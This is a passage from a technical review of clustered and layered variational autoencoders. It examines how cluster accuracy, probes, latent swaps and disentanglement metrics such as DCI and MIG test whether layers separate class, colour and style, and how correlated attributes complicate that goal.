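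Stirn and colleagues then replaced the equal weights with a Dirichlet process, a prior over weights that favours a few large clusters. With separately learned component widths, this model used three of the 40 components, one for each group. But the researcher still influences the count through a concentration parameter, $\alpha$. In one experiment with 100 available components, the model used an average of 1 component at $\alpha = 0.1$, 15.8 at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.2 at $\alpha = 10$. These results show that a model's use of fifty components is poor evidence that the data contain fifty groups. They don't show that VLAC's or MFCVAE's clusters are arbitrary, because the tested models had a single layer.

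### Components that are not groups of images

Some newer models use mixture priors for other purposes. *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026) builds its mixture from the codes of a previously trained autoencoder and keeps it frozen while the new model trains. The components describe where the earlier autoencoder placed the data, and the new model has to adapt to them.

PDGMM-VAE gives every latent variable its own one-dimensional Gaussian mixture. Wei and Sun designed it for independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate signals from measurements that blend them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Each latent variable stands for one signal, and its mixture describes how often the signal takes each value. A signal that is usually either high or low needs a distribution with two peaks, and a single Gaussian has only one.

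In tests with three artificial signals, the recovered signals correlated with the true ones at 0.991 to 0.999 when the blending was linear, and at 0.959 to 0.994 when it was nonlinear. But Wei and Sun point out that the individual Gaussian components need not match the true ones, because different sets of Gaussians can add up to nearly the same curve. The components may therefore have no clear meaning even though the latent variable does, so a good fit to the distribution of codes is not enough to justify naming a component.

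Wei and Sun also prove that giving each latent variable a different prior removes an ambiguity that arises when all the priors are the same, where swapping two variables throughout the model leaves the objective unchanged. The proof assumes fixed priors, but PDGMM-VAE learns them. A second training run could swap two signals together with their priors and reach the same objective, so a reader can't assume that variable 1 means the same thing in both runs.

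LBM-VAE clusters the latent variables as well as the images. Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, treat the codes as a table with a row for each image and a column for each latent variable. The model sorts the rows into $K$ clusters and the columns into at most $L$ groups. Every pairing of a row cluster $k$ with a column group $l$ has its own Gaussian:

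$$z_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{kl}, \sigma_{kl}^2)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is latent variable $j$ of image $i$. MFCVAE's designers have to decide in advance how many latent variables each layer gets, while LBM-VAE learns the sizes of its groups.

Essalih and colleagues trained it on 3DShapes with 15 latent variables, four image clusters and up to six groups of variables. One group controlled only the object's orientation, another only the wall colour and a third only the scale. One group had no effect on the image, and one still mixed object colour, floor colour and shape. Over ten runs, the model's average DCI disentanglement was 0.899, against 0.848 for the best of the four alternatives. This difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

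Like a layer, each of these groups can hold one attribute. But all the groups share a single clustering of the images, so LBM-VAE can't sort the same images by shape in one group and by wall colour in another. Essalih and colleagues plan to give each group its own clustering, which would combine learned groups of variables with the separate clusterings that VLAC and MFCVAE already have.

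## Whether clusters match classes that people recognise

Willetts and colleagues judged by eye that most of VLAC's layer-3 clusters correspond to digits, but this doesn't show how often the match fails. If a dataset has labels, researchers can measure this with cluster accuracy. They hide the labels during training, assign each cluster to a class afterwards, and count the images whose cluster was assigned to their true class. This tests the second premise of interpretability, that a layer's components correspond to values of one attribute, but only for labelled attributes.

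### Two ways to match clusters to classes

Jiang and colleagues define cluster accuracy as

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_{m} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[t_i = m(c_i)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $t_i$ is the true class of image $i$, $c_i$ is its cluster, and $m$ maps clusters to classes. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In their version the mapping is one-to-one, so two clusters can't share a class. Ten clusters and ten classes allow 3,628,800 such mappings, and a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

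Falck and colleagues match clusters to classes one-to-one when a layer has equal numbers of each. When a layer has more clusters than classes, they follow Willetts and colleagues and give each cluster its most frequent class, so several clusters can share a class.

Suppose cluster A holds 60 images of 3s and 10 of 8s, and cluster B holds 30 of 3s and 20 of 8s. Both clusters contain mostly 3s, so majority matching labels both "3" and gets 90 of the 120 images right, or 75%. One-to-one matching must give the clusters different labels, so it gets at most 80 right, or 67%.

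The two methods also have different minimum scores. Majority matching can't score below the share of the most common class. In SVHN's test set that class is the digit 1, which makes up about 20% of the 26,032 images, according to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020). In MNIST the most common digit makes up 11%. One-to-one matching with ten clusters and ten classes can fall to 10% but no lower, because the average score over all possible mappings is 10% and the best mapping can't be worse than the average.

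### Scores on SVHN and MNIST

Most of the comparison figures for SVHN come from three other papers. *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (2017) introduced IMSAT, a network that learns cluster labels directly. Kilinc and Uysal introduced ACOL-GAR in *Learning Latent Representations in Neural Networks for Clustering through Pseudo Supervision* (2018). Neither model generates images. Charakorn, Thawornwattana and colleagues tested a version of GMVAE and their own extension of it, SPLIT-GMVAE, in *An Explicit Local and Global Representation Disentanglement Framework* (2020).

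| Model | Year | Clusters | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer equivalent of VLAC | 2019 | 50 | 25.2% |
| VLAC, clusters in layer 3 | 2019 | 50 | 35.1% |
| VLAC, clusters in layers 2 and 3 | 2019 | 50 in layer 3 | 37.8% |
| MFCVAE | 2021 | 200 in layer 1 | 56.25% |
| GMVAE | 2020 | 10 | 35.7% |
| GMVAE | 2020 | 30 | 61.1% |
| SPLIT-GMVAE | 2020 | 10 | 40.8% |
| SPLIT-GMVAE | 2020 | 30 | 73.5% |
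| IMSAT | 2017 | 10 | 57.3% |
| ACOL-GAR | 2018 | 10 | 76.8% |

The most useful comparison for judging layers is between VLAC and its single-layer equivalent, because both have 50 clusters for the digit. The single-layer model scored only about five points more than labelling every image "1" would. VLAC with clusters in layer 3 scored ten points more than the single-layer model. Willetts and colleagues also credit the five extra clusters in layer 2 with a gain of 2.7 points, but this is smaller than the spread of 3.8 points they report for VLAC without those clusters.

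On SVHN, MFCVAE scored well above VLAC and also above VaDE, which reached 30.8% at best when Falck and colleagues trained it. On MNIST, MFCVAE averaged 92.02% on test images and 91.85% on training images, so its clusters match digits about as well on images outside the training set. Falck and colleagues trained two versions of VaDE. The one that reached 30.8% on SVHN averaged 92.65% and the other averaged 89.1%, so MFCVAE has no clear lead over VaDE on MNIST. Both models score below ACOL-GAR (98.3%) and IMSAT (98.4%).

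Papers disagree about the SVHN score of one baseline, DEC, an earlier non-generative method. Willetts and colleagues list 56.0%, while Kilinc and Uysal, Charakorn and colleagues, and Falck and colleagues all list 11.9%. Whether VLAC does much worse or much better than DEC depends on which figure is used.

Generating images doesn't seem to limit how well these models' clusters match recognised classes. *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Clustered Generator Model* (2019) reports 85.15% on SVHN and 98.35% on MNIST for a generative model with a single clustering. Courrier and Biernacki (2026), in *From Unsupervised to Guided Clustering*, still rank ACOL-GAR first on SVHN, but their comparison omits the 2019 model.

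*Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes a model that clusters images without being told how many classes there are. On MNIST it scored 97.9% with an average of 10.1 clusters, so surplus clusters can't explain the score. On Fashion-MNIST it found an average of 11.2 clusters but scored only 64.1%. A model can therefore find about the right number of clusters without those clusters closely matching the classes.

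### How surplus clusters affect the score

Majority matching can give a good score to a clustering that contains no information. If 100 images, ten of each digit, are paired at random, each pair takes the class of one of its members, so at least half the images count as correct. On average, one pair in eleven contains two images of the same digit, which raises the expected score to about 55%. With 100 clusters of one image each, the score would be 100%.

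This effect nearly disappears when clusters are large. If SVHN's test images were spread evenly, each of VLAC's 50 clusters would hold about 520 and each of MFCVAE's 200 about 130. In a random group of 520 images, the digit 1 is almost always the most common, because it leads the next digit by about 20 images on average. Random assignment would score about 0.1 points above the 20% minimum with 50 clusters and just under one point above it with 200, so the effect explains almost none of MFCVAE's 56.25%.

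It matters more on 3DShapes, where Falck and colleagues' test sets each held only 960 images. MFCVAE has 60 clusters in the layer that encodes object shape, or about 16 images per cluster. With random groups of that size, the baseline for the four shapes is about 38% rather than 25%. The model scored 88.5% and 90.1% on the two subsets, so the clusters clearly track shape.

Surplus clusters also raise the score for a reason unrelated to chance. Splitting a cluster can never lower majority accuracy. If a cluster of 60 threes and 40 eights splits at random, threes probably remain the majority in both halves and the score stays the same. If it splits by stroke width, and the eights happen to have thicker strokes, one half may become mostly eights and the score rises. In the table, going from 10 to 30 clusters raised the score by 25 points for GMVAE and 33 for SPLIT-GMVAE. Kilinc and Uysal report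 average GMVAE scores on MNIST of 82.3% with 10 clusters, 87.8% with 16 and 92.8% with 30.

Some of MFCVAE's lead over VLAC may therefore come from having four times as many clusters for the digit. It trails ACOL-GAR by, if anything, more than the 20 points in the table, because Kilinc and Uysal used ten clusters and one-to-one matching.

Surplus clusters have a drawback for readers because one class may occupy many of them. If every digit filled 20 of the 200 clusters in MFCVAE's digit layer and no cluster mixed digits, majority accuracy would be 100%. One-to-one matching would give 5%, because 190 clusters would be left unmatched. Normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match, would be about 0.61 if divided by the average of the cluster and digit entropies. The prior would not indicate which 20 clusters hold the same digit. Majority matching groups them by using labels,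 which the model was supposed to do without.

The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across clusters. A score of 56% could mean that every cluster is 56% pure, or that 45% of the images sit in perfectly pure clusters and the rest in clusters no better than chance, since $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. A model of the second kind would be much easier to use, if someone reported the purity of each cluster.

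### Hints about which attribute counts

The best-scoring models often include a hint that the digit is what matters. For ACOL-GAR, for example, Kilinc and Uysal rotate and flip each image to make eight versions, then train a network to recognise which version it is given. The network has 20 outputs for each version, and an added training term pushes each of the 20 to respond to different images. An ordinary clustering method then sorts the network's internal activations into ten groups.

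Rotating an image doesn't change its colours, so the network can't use overall colour for this task, but it can use the shape of the digit. The results depend heavily on the choice of transformation. On MNIST, adding only a half-turn gave 96.8% accuracy, while adding only a quarter-turn gave 72.5%. When Kilinc and Uysal used scaling or shearing instead, some groups formed, but they did not correspond to digits.

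IMSAT's input gives it some help in finding the classes. For SVHN, it receives GIST features, 960 numbers that summarise each image, instead of raw pixels. For three other sets of photographs, it receives features from a pretrained network, because colour would otherwise dominate.

SPLIT-GMVAE guides its clustering with a copy of each image that has been cut into small patches and shuffled. One group of latent variables has to reconstruct this copy, which keeps the image's colours but loses the digit. A separate group, which contains the clusters, can then encode the overall layout. Charakorn and colleagues say that SVHN accuracy is not useful for comparing clustering algorithms, because an algorithm that sorts by background colour may be just as good. They consider it a moderately good test of which attributes a model tends to cluster by. Their own model's accuracy is lower because it sorts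 some images by whether neighbouring digits are visible, which is a real property of the images.

Courrier and Biernacki explicitly guide the clustering by training their model to reconstruct an MNIST image from a black-and-white SVHN image of the same digit. It scored 62.1%, while the same model trained to reconstruct its own input scored 11.6%, close to the minimum for ten clusters. Removing the colour was therefore not enough to make the clusters match the digits. The 62.1% is not an unsupervised result, because pairing the images requires the digit labels.

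VLAC and MFCVAE have no comparable hint in their training objectives, so their lower scores are better evidence of what layered clusters find unaided. Labels still influenced both designs. Falck and colleagues chose MFCVAE's settings partly by accuracy on the training labels, and Willetts and colleagues gave VLAC 50 clusters in layer 3 because an earlier model had encoded the digit in that layer.

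### Clusters without labels

These models are also supposed to find groupings for which no labels exist. Willetts and colleagues named VLAC's layer-2 clusters "colour temperature" after looking at one column of decoded images for each. Falck and colleagues chose the names "stroke width" on MNIST and "background colour" on SVHN from grids of the ten real images that the model assigned most confidently to each cluster. With 50 background clusters on SVHN, each grid shows ten images from a cluster that contains about 520 on average, and those ten are the most likely to look alike.

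Such names can be tested without human labels, because the pixels contain the relevant quantity. For colour temperature, one could subtract the average blue value from the average red value in every test image, and then compute

$$1 - \frac{\text{average variance within clusters}}{\text{variance over all images}}$$

Five random clusters would score close to 0, while five clusters that divided the range of an evenly spread measure into equal parts would score 0.96. Repeating the calculation for brightness and contrast would show whether either describes the clusters better than "colour temperature". Counting dark pixels along a stroke would provide a similar test for "stroke width".

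3DShapes has colour labels, so clusters can be checked against them directly. MFCVAE's colour layer matched floor colour with 99.5% accuracy in one subset and wall colour with 100% in the other, using 20 clusters for ten colours. This is the best evidence that a layer someone would call "colour" by eye does sort by colour. The test was easy, though, because no other colour varied in either subset.

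### What could count as a wrong cluster

Falck and colleagues defend their modest SVHN score by saying that label accuracy is a by-product of their method, not its aim. They argue that real exploratory work has no labels, and that the clustering that best matches a label need not be the best set of clusterings. This is a reasonable defence of the low score.

But it leaves the second premise hard to refute, because clusters that don't match the digit may match something else that nobody has labelled. A high score is good evidence that clusters correspond to a class people recognise, but a low score proves little until someone proposes another attribute and measures it.

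Some failures can be detected without a correct partition to compare against. A cluster is wrong if its members have no more in common than images picked at random, and its name is wrong if new images assigned to the cluster don't fit the name. The variance calculation above can detect both failures for any attribute that someone can compute, as long as they choose the attribute before looking at the test images.

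Clusters that suit one purpose may also be wrong for another. Courrier and Biernacki sorted sleep records from 50,000 people into three clusters. One model received the severity of each person's sleep apnoea as an input. It put the severe cases in one cluster and divided everyone else by how long they slept, so the other two clusters had almost identical levels of apnoea. A second model predicted apnoea from the other measurements, and its clusters ran from low to high risk, with some overlap. The first model's clusters would suit a study of sleep duration, but for a doctor screening patients for apnoea, the two with similar apnoea levels should have been a single cluster.

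## Whether class, colour and style are kept apart

Cluster accuracy measures one layer at a time, so MFCVAE's accuracy at sorting MNIST by digit in layer 2 would stay the same even if layer 1 also recorded the digit. Testing the first premise of interpretability, that each layer controls one attribute, requires comparing the layers.

Class, colour and style are kept apart when each attribute appears in only one layer (no duplication), each layer holds only one attribute (no mixing), and changing one layer leaves the other attributes unchanged (no side effects). A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If layer 1 holds digit and colour and layer 2 holds slant, the model mixes attributes but duplicates none. If both layers hold only colour, it duplicates without mixing. Side effects also depend on the decoder. If the decoder draws wide digits with thicker strokes, changing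 the width also changes the stroke, even when each has its own layer.

A two-layer model must mix factors when the data vary in more than two ways. The 3DShapes subsets used for MFCVAE vary in shape, scale, orientation and one colour, so a two-layer model that records all four must put at least two of them in the same layer. At best, it can keep colour in a separate layer from the other three.

### Probing the layers of MFCVAE

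Falck and colleagues used probes to look for duplication. For each labelled attribute, they trained one small network to predict it from layer 1, another from layer 2 and a third from both. Each network had a single hidden layer of 100 units. The table gives the average accuracy on test images over three runs. Chance is the approximate accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

| Attribute | Chance | Layer that clusters by it | Other layer | Both layers |
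|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit | 11% | 94.95% | 17.34% | 95.27% |
| SVHN, digit | 20% | 69.46% | 22.30% | 70.39% |
| 3DShapes with varying floor, floor colour | 10% | 100.00% | 20.00% | 100.00% |
| 3DShapes with varying floor, shape | 25% | 95.00% | 32.43% | 95.18% |
| 3DShapes with varying wall, wall colour | 10% | 100.00% | 73.40% | 99.97% |
| 3DShapes with varying wall, shape | 25% | 98.26% | 24.41% | 98.19% |

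On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect prediction is 100%, MNIST's style layer scores about 7% at predicting the digit, and SVHN's background layer scores about 3%. But the shape layer scores about 70% at predicting wall colour.

The small excess on MNIST may come from a correlation between digit and style rather than from duplication. Ones tend to be thin, so a layer that held only style would still help a probe predict the digit. This can't explain the wall-colour result, because each 3DShapes subset contains every combination of its factors exactly once. Shape, scale and orientation can't be used to predict wall colour there, so the shape layer must encode the colour itself. Floor colour leaked much less with the same network and settings. Falck and colleagues conclude from all the results that the layers hold separate characteristics, which fits five of the six rows well.

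The low figure for SVHN's background layer is limited evidence of separation, because the model encodes the digit poorly overall. Even with both layers, the probe misclassifies about 30% of the digits.

Falck and colleagues probed MNIST and SVHN only for the digit, the one attribute with labels, so their results don't show whether the digit layers also contain stroke width or background colour. This is easy to check on MNIST. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) provides tools that measure each digit's stroke thickness, length, width, height and slant, and a probe could be trained to predict these measurements from the digit layer.

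### Swapping a layer between two images

A probe shows what a layer contains, but the decoder may not use it. To test for side effects, Falck and colleagues took two images from different style clusters, encoded both, and used the centre of each layer's Gaussian as its code. They then exchanged the style codes and decoded the new pairs:

$$\hat x^{(1)} = g\big(z_1^{(1)}, z_2^{(2)}\big), \qquad \hat x^{(2)} = g\big(z_1^{(2)}, z_2^{(1)}\big)$$

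Exchanging the style codes of two images gives two new images. If the layers are separate, each new image combines the digit of one original with the style of the other. With only two layers, exchanging the digit codes instead would give the same two images.

On MNIST and 3DShapes, the swap transferred the style or colour for a wide range of clusters, and the digit or shape usually stayed the same. This suggests that the decoder takes wall colour mainly from the colour layer and makes little use of the copy in the shape layer. The model would then fail on duplication but pass on side effects. Falck and colleagues judged the swaps by eye. Because 3DShapes labels every factor, a classifier could check whether each swapped image has the colour of one original and the shape, scale and orientation of the other.

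Swaps worked less well on SVHN. In one failure, the new codes combined a white digit with a white background, and the decoder produced artefacts. Falck and colleagues suggest that this happened because the combination is so rare in the real world. A white digit on a white background would also be invisible, so there was no good image for the decoder to produce. House numbers have to stand out, so the digit's colour depends on the background's. A layer that stores "white 3" therefore can't be combined with every background. If the layer stored only the shape, the decoder could produce the digit in a contrasting colour.

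### Scores for duplication and mixing

Researchers who compare many models usually reduce separation to a few numbers. Two of them come from the same table of importances, $R_{jk}$, which records how much latent variable $j$ helps to predict factor $k$. DCI disentanglement (DCI-D), the score used in the Boxhead experiments, is high when each latent variable matters for only one factor. DCI completeness (DCI-C) is high when each factor depends on only a few latent variables:

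$$\text{DCI-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(\hat R_{\cdot k}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors, $\hat R_{\cdot k}$ is column $k$ rescaled to sum to one, and $H$ is the entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

The third score, the mutual information gap (MIG), comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor $v_k$, it takes the two latent variables that carry the most information about the factor and subtracts the lower amount from the higher:

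$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)}; v_k) - I(z_{(2)}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Dividing by the factor's entropy keeps each gap between 0 and 1.

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose a model has three latent variables and the data vary in digit and colour. If one variable records the digit and the other two each record the colour, DCI-D is 1, DCI-C is about 0.68 and MIG is 0.5. If one variable records every combination of digit and colour and the other two record nothing, DCI-D is 0, while DCI-C and MIG are both 1. So DCI-D detects mixing, while DCI-C and MIG detect duplication. None of the three can detect side effects, because they are computed without running the decoder.

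These metrics also measure individual latent variables rather than layers, so a model with one colour variable in every layer could have a perfect DCI-D. Summing the importances within each layer before computing the entropies would test the layers themselves.

### Penalties within and between layers

A common way to encourage separation is to penalise total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent variables depend on each other in the aggregate posterior:

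$$\mathrm{TC}\big(q(z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

It is zero when the variables are independent. If two variables each take two equally common values and always agree, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

Chen and colleagues showed that the usual KL penalty already contains this term. With an independent prior, the penalty's charge for a mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior splits into two parts:

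$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathrm{TC}\big(q(z)\big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

β-TCVAE gives more weight to total correlation. Among the models trained on simple shapes and synthetic faces, those with lower total correlation tended to have a higher MIG. But independent variables need not be meaningful, as *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) points out. If stroke width and slant were independent standard Gaussians, their sum and difference would also be independent, and a model could store those instead.

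A penalty can also weight dependence between groups of latent variables differently from dependence within them, as Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018) did in *Structured Disentangled Representations*. On MNIST, one group was a discrete variable with ten values and the other was ten continuous variables for style. When they swept the variable for thickness from $-3$ to $3$, the digit stayed the same, whereas in a β-VAE it changed. On simple shapes, however, their DCI score of 0.39 was no better than the β-VAE's 0.41. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, give another reason to work with groups: a single attribute may need several latent variables.

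Liu and Han (2026), in *Beyond Flat Latent*, a paper for a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, brought both kinds of penalty to a ladder. Their model is a VLAE, so it has no clusters. The objective adds weight to two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \beta_\ell\, \mathrm{TC}\big(q(z_\ell)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z_1, \dots, z_L)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} q(z_\ell)\Big)$$

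The within-layer penalty, with each $\beta_\ell$ above 1, pushes the variables in a layer to be independent of one another. The between-layer penalty does the same for whole layers, which discourages them from encoding the same information.

An ordinary ladder already penalises dependence between layers. Its KL penalty counts each layer's information separately, so it includes, with a weight of 1, the kind of excess that Li, Murkute and colleagues measured on MNIST. Liu and Han's extra term raises that weight to $1 + \gamma$. They estimate both penalties from small batches of images, which introduces a bias that grows as the batches shrink.

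### What the penalties achieved

Liu and Han compared their model with others on 3DShapes and two further datasets. MPI3D-Real has seven factors and contains 103,680 photographs of objects on a robot arm. Cars3D has three factors and contains 16,185 images of cars. Their model had ten latent variables in four layers, four in the deepest and two in each of the others. β-VAE, DAVA and α-TCVAE have a single layer. The table gives DCI-D, DCI-C and MIG, in that order, averaged over five random starts.

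| Model | 3DShapes | MPI3D-Real | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.28 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.08 / 0.03 |
| DAVA | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.12 / 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.28 / 0.13 |
| α-TCVAE | 0.72 / 0.62 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.20 / 0.08 |
| NVAE | 0.10 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.11 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| VLAE | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.09 / 0.05 |
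| Liu and Han | 0.92 / 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.30 / 0.11 |

On 3DShapes, the plain ladder has a higher DCI-D than every single-layer model, and the penalties add another 0.06. On MPI3D-Real, the plain ladder does worse than a β-VAE, so the advantage of layers on artificial scenes didn't carry over to photographs. The penalties raise its score to 0.40, compared with 0.38 for α-TCVAE, but that difference is within the spread between runs, and α-TCVAE has the higher MIG. A DCI-D of about 0.4 means that many latent variables still mix factors, so a person would find this model much harder to read than the 3DShapes one.

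Liu and Han attribute NVAE's low scores to its stacked hierarchy, in which layers jointly model the image. The evidence doesn't justify this conclusion, because the baselines had only about a million parameters each, too few for a good test of a design built for millions of latent variables. A small stacked model also did well in the Boxhead experiments.

Liu and Han tested the effect of each penalty by training models on 3DShapes with three layers of three latent variables each, then varying one latent variable at a time. Without the extra penalties, the model duplicated wall colour across layers, since variables in all three layers changed it. The model also mixed factors, since one variable in the deepest layer changed object colour, shape, scale and wall colour together.

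The within-layer penalty made the variables more specialised. Two variables in the deepest layer that had each changed about four factors now changed two. The between-layer penalty gathered wall and floor colour in the deepest layer, although some variables there still mixed several factors. The sweeps looked cleanest with both penalties, but some mixing remained. DCI-D was 0.32 with neither penalty, 0.72 with the within-layer penalty, 0.68 with the between-layer penalty and 0.86 with both.

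The starting score of 0.32 is surprisingly low, since a plain VLAE with one more latent variable in its lowest layer averaged 0.78 in another of Liu and Han's experiments. Measured from that baseline, the two penalties together raise the score by 0.08 instead of 0.54. The placement of the colours is also odd. Liu and Han expect shallow layers to hold colour and deep layers to hold global structure, but the penalties reduced duplication without producing that order.

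The other experiment varied how the ten latent variables were divided among the layers. Each allocation below lists the layers from the deepest to the one nearest the image. The scores are DCI-D on 3DShapes, averaged over five starts.

| Layers | Allocation | VLAE | Liu and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 6 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6, 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 4 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
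| 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The choice of allocation changes the plain VLAE's score more than the penalties do in the best configuration. Every two-layer plain ladder scores below the single-layer β-VAE's 0.58. The main comparison uses the best of the nine allocations, which favours both ladders over the single-layer models. MFCVAE was similarly sensitive, and Falck and colleagues had to set the width of its style layer within a narrow range.

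Liu and Han also swept variables in a four-layer model of CelebA. A variable in the second-deepest layer changed face width, one in the next layer changed the smile, and one in the layer nearest the image changed the lighting. The closest matching variables in α-TCVAE changed more of the face, and its width variable also changed the person's apparent gender. These are a few chosen examples, judged by eye.

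The scores need some caution because DCI-D can rise with the number of latent variables per factor. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, computed the scores on artificial codes with a known structure. When the codes mixed the factors linearly, DCI-D was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latent variables as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many. Liu and Han used ten latent variables, which is 1.7 times the number of factors in 3DShapes and 3.3 times the number in Cars3D, so comparing scores within a dataset is safer than comparing them between datasets. Joshi and colleagues did not test noisy encoders or discrete factors, both of which occur here.

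### Correlated attributes

Liu and Han object to single-layer methods partly because real attributes are often correlated. But the factors are independent in all three datasets for which they report scores, so the scores don't measure how well a ladder works when factors are correlated.

In MNIST, zeros tend to be wide and ones narrow. Suppose half the images are zeros and half are ones, and that 90% of the zeros but only 10% of the ones are wide. Narrow zeros and wide ones then make up 10% of the data. If digit and width each had their own layer, an independent prior would produce these combinations 50% of the time. This mismatch lowers the model's average log-probability by about 0.37 nats per image, which is the mutual information between digit and width, so training favours models that do not keep the two separate.

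Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version. They assume that the prior makes the latent variables independent, that the true factors are dependent, and that a smooth, invertible function maps the factors to the latent variables. The model can then match the data distribution only if some latent variable depends on more than one factor. If each variable depended on a single factor, the variables would be dependent like the factors, but the prior makes them independent. The same reasoning applies to whole layers of latent variables. The mixture priors of VLAC and MFCVAE don't avoid the problem, because they make the layers independent too.

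A ladder can satisfy its prior by storing width relative to the digit. One layer would record the digit and another would record its width as a rank among digits of the same class, such as "wide for a one" or "narrow for a zero". This rank is independent of the class, so the layers would be independent. Changing the width layer would not change the digit, but changing a one to a zero would also make it wider. A reader could accept this side effect if they knew that the layer stored relative width. However, the objective does not guarantee this solution.

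Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, all with a single layer. In one set of experiments, they made object size and orientation in 3DShapes increasingly correlated and measured how hard the two were to separate in the codes. Their entanglement score for this pair rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation strengthened, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. In models trained on the most strongly correlated data, one latent variable typically changed size and orientation along the trend, and another changed them against it. The effect was smaller on two other datasets. The standard scores, computed over all factors at once, did not reveal the problem, so a model can have a good average DCI-D even if it mixes two factors.

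Weaker correlations do less damage. Chen and colleagues varied how often different poses occurred in a set of synthetic faces, with the most common pose at most four times as frequent as the rarest. β-TCVAE could still separate the two pose factors in every version, although fewer runs succeeded. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that doesn't penalise dependence. On 3DShapes, its DCI score fell from 0.837 to about 0.80 when up to three pairs of factors were correlated, a smaller drop than the spread between its three runs with uncorrelated factors.

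### Whether separation is the right target

If foot length and height nearly always rise together, a single "size" variable describes the data well. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons to separate them. The correlation may be different in new data, a person may want to change one attribute alone, and a decision about one attribute may be unfair if it also depends on a protected attribute such as sex. The second matters most for interpretation, because someone who can't change one attribute at a time can't tell which one the model is using.

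Some attributes can't change alone, though. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance. All three can be measured, but the current can't change unless the voltage or resistance does too. Liu and Han's variable for face width also altered the smile slightly. They count this as leftover mixing, but smiling widens a face, so a model without that link would be less accurate.

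Separation and statistical independence are different goals, and using an independent prior conflates them. A reader needs a code to mean the same thing whatever the other layers contain. Some codes can meet this requirement and still usually occur together, as long as the prior can represent the link. LTVAE's tables between clusterings can represent it, but a ladder's prior can't. Liu and Han say they want to preserve meaningful dependencies between layers, but their between-layer penalty reaches zero only when the layers are independent.

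Several researchers have tried to loosen this connection. Esmaeili and colleagues modelled newsgroup messages with two groups of 25 topics, penalising dependence between the groups lightly and dependence within them heavily. The model learned distinct but correlated topics, such as religion and Middle East politics, while a standard model with 50 topics showed no significant correlations. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) compares methods trained on correlated data and tested on uncorrelated data. Methods that forced attributes to be independent lost information about them, while those that avoided the constraint kept redundant information. The paper's own method, which requires independence only within groupings it discovers during training, lost the least information and kept redundancy fairly low.

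A more radical option is to define attributes without referring to how often their values occur together. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define them by how they act on the observed data, so the definition stays the same when the correlations change. But some other constraint has to replace the assumption of independence. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that without one, many sets of latent variables describe the data equally well and the idea of a "true" factor becomes meaningless.

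Codes that mix factors can still contain the information a reader needs. The 3DShapes model that mixed size and orientation could reconstruct combinations that never occurred in its training data. Esmaeili and colleagues found something similar on MNIST when they retrained the model without combinations such as thick 7s and narrow 0s, then tested it on reconstructing the missing images.

Träuble and colleagues also separated mixed codes after training. They fitted a linear regression from the two mixed latent variables to the true size and orientation, using labels for just 100 images. This cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. The regression is less suitable for digit class, because it can fail when an attribute's values have no natural order. They found that a small neural network can do better in such cases. They also trained models on pairs of images that differed in only one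 factor, without labelling which one, and many of the models reached a perfect DCI score despite the correlation.

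## Why a given layer learns a given attribute, and whether retraining repeats it

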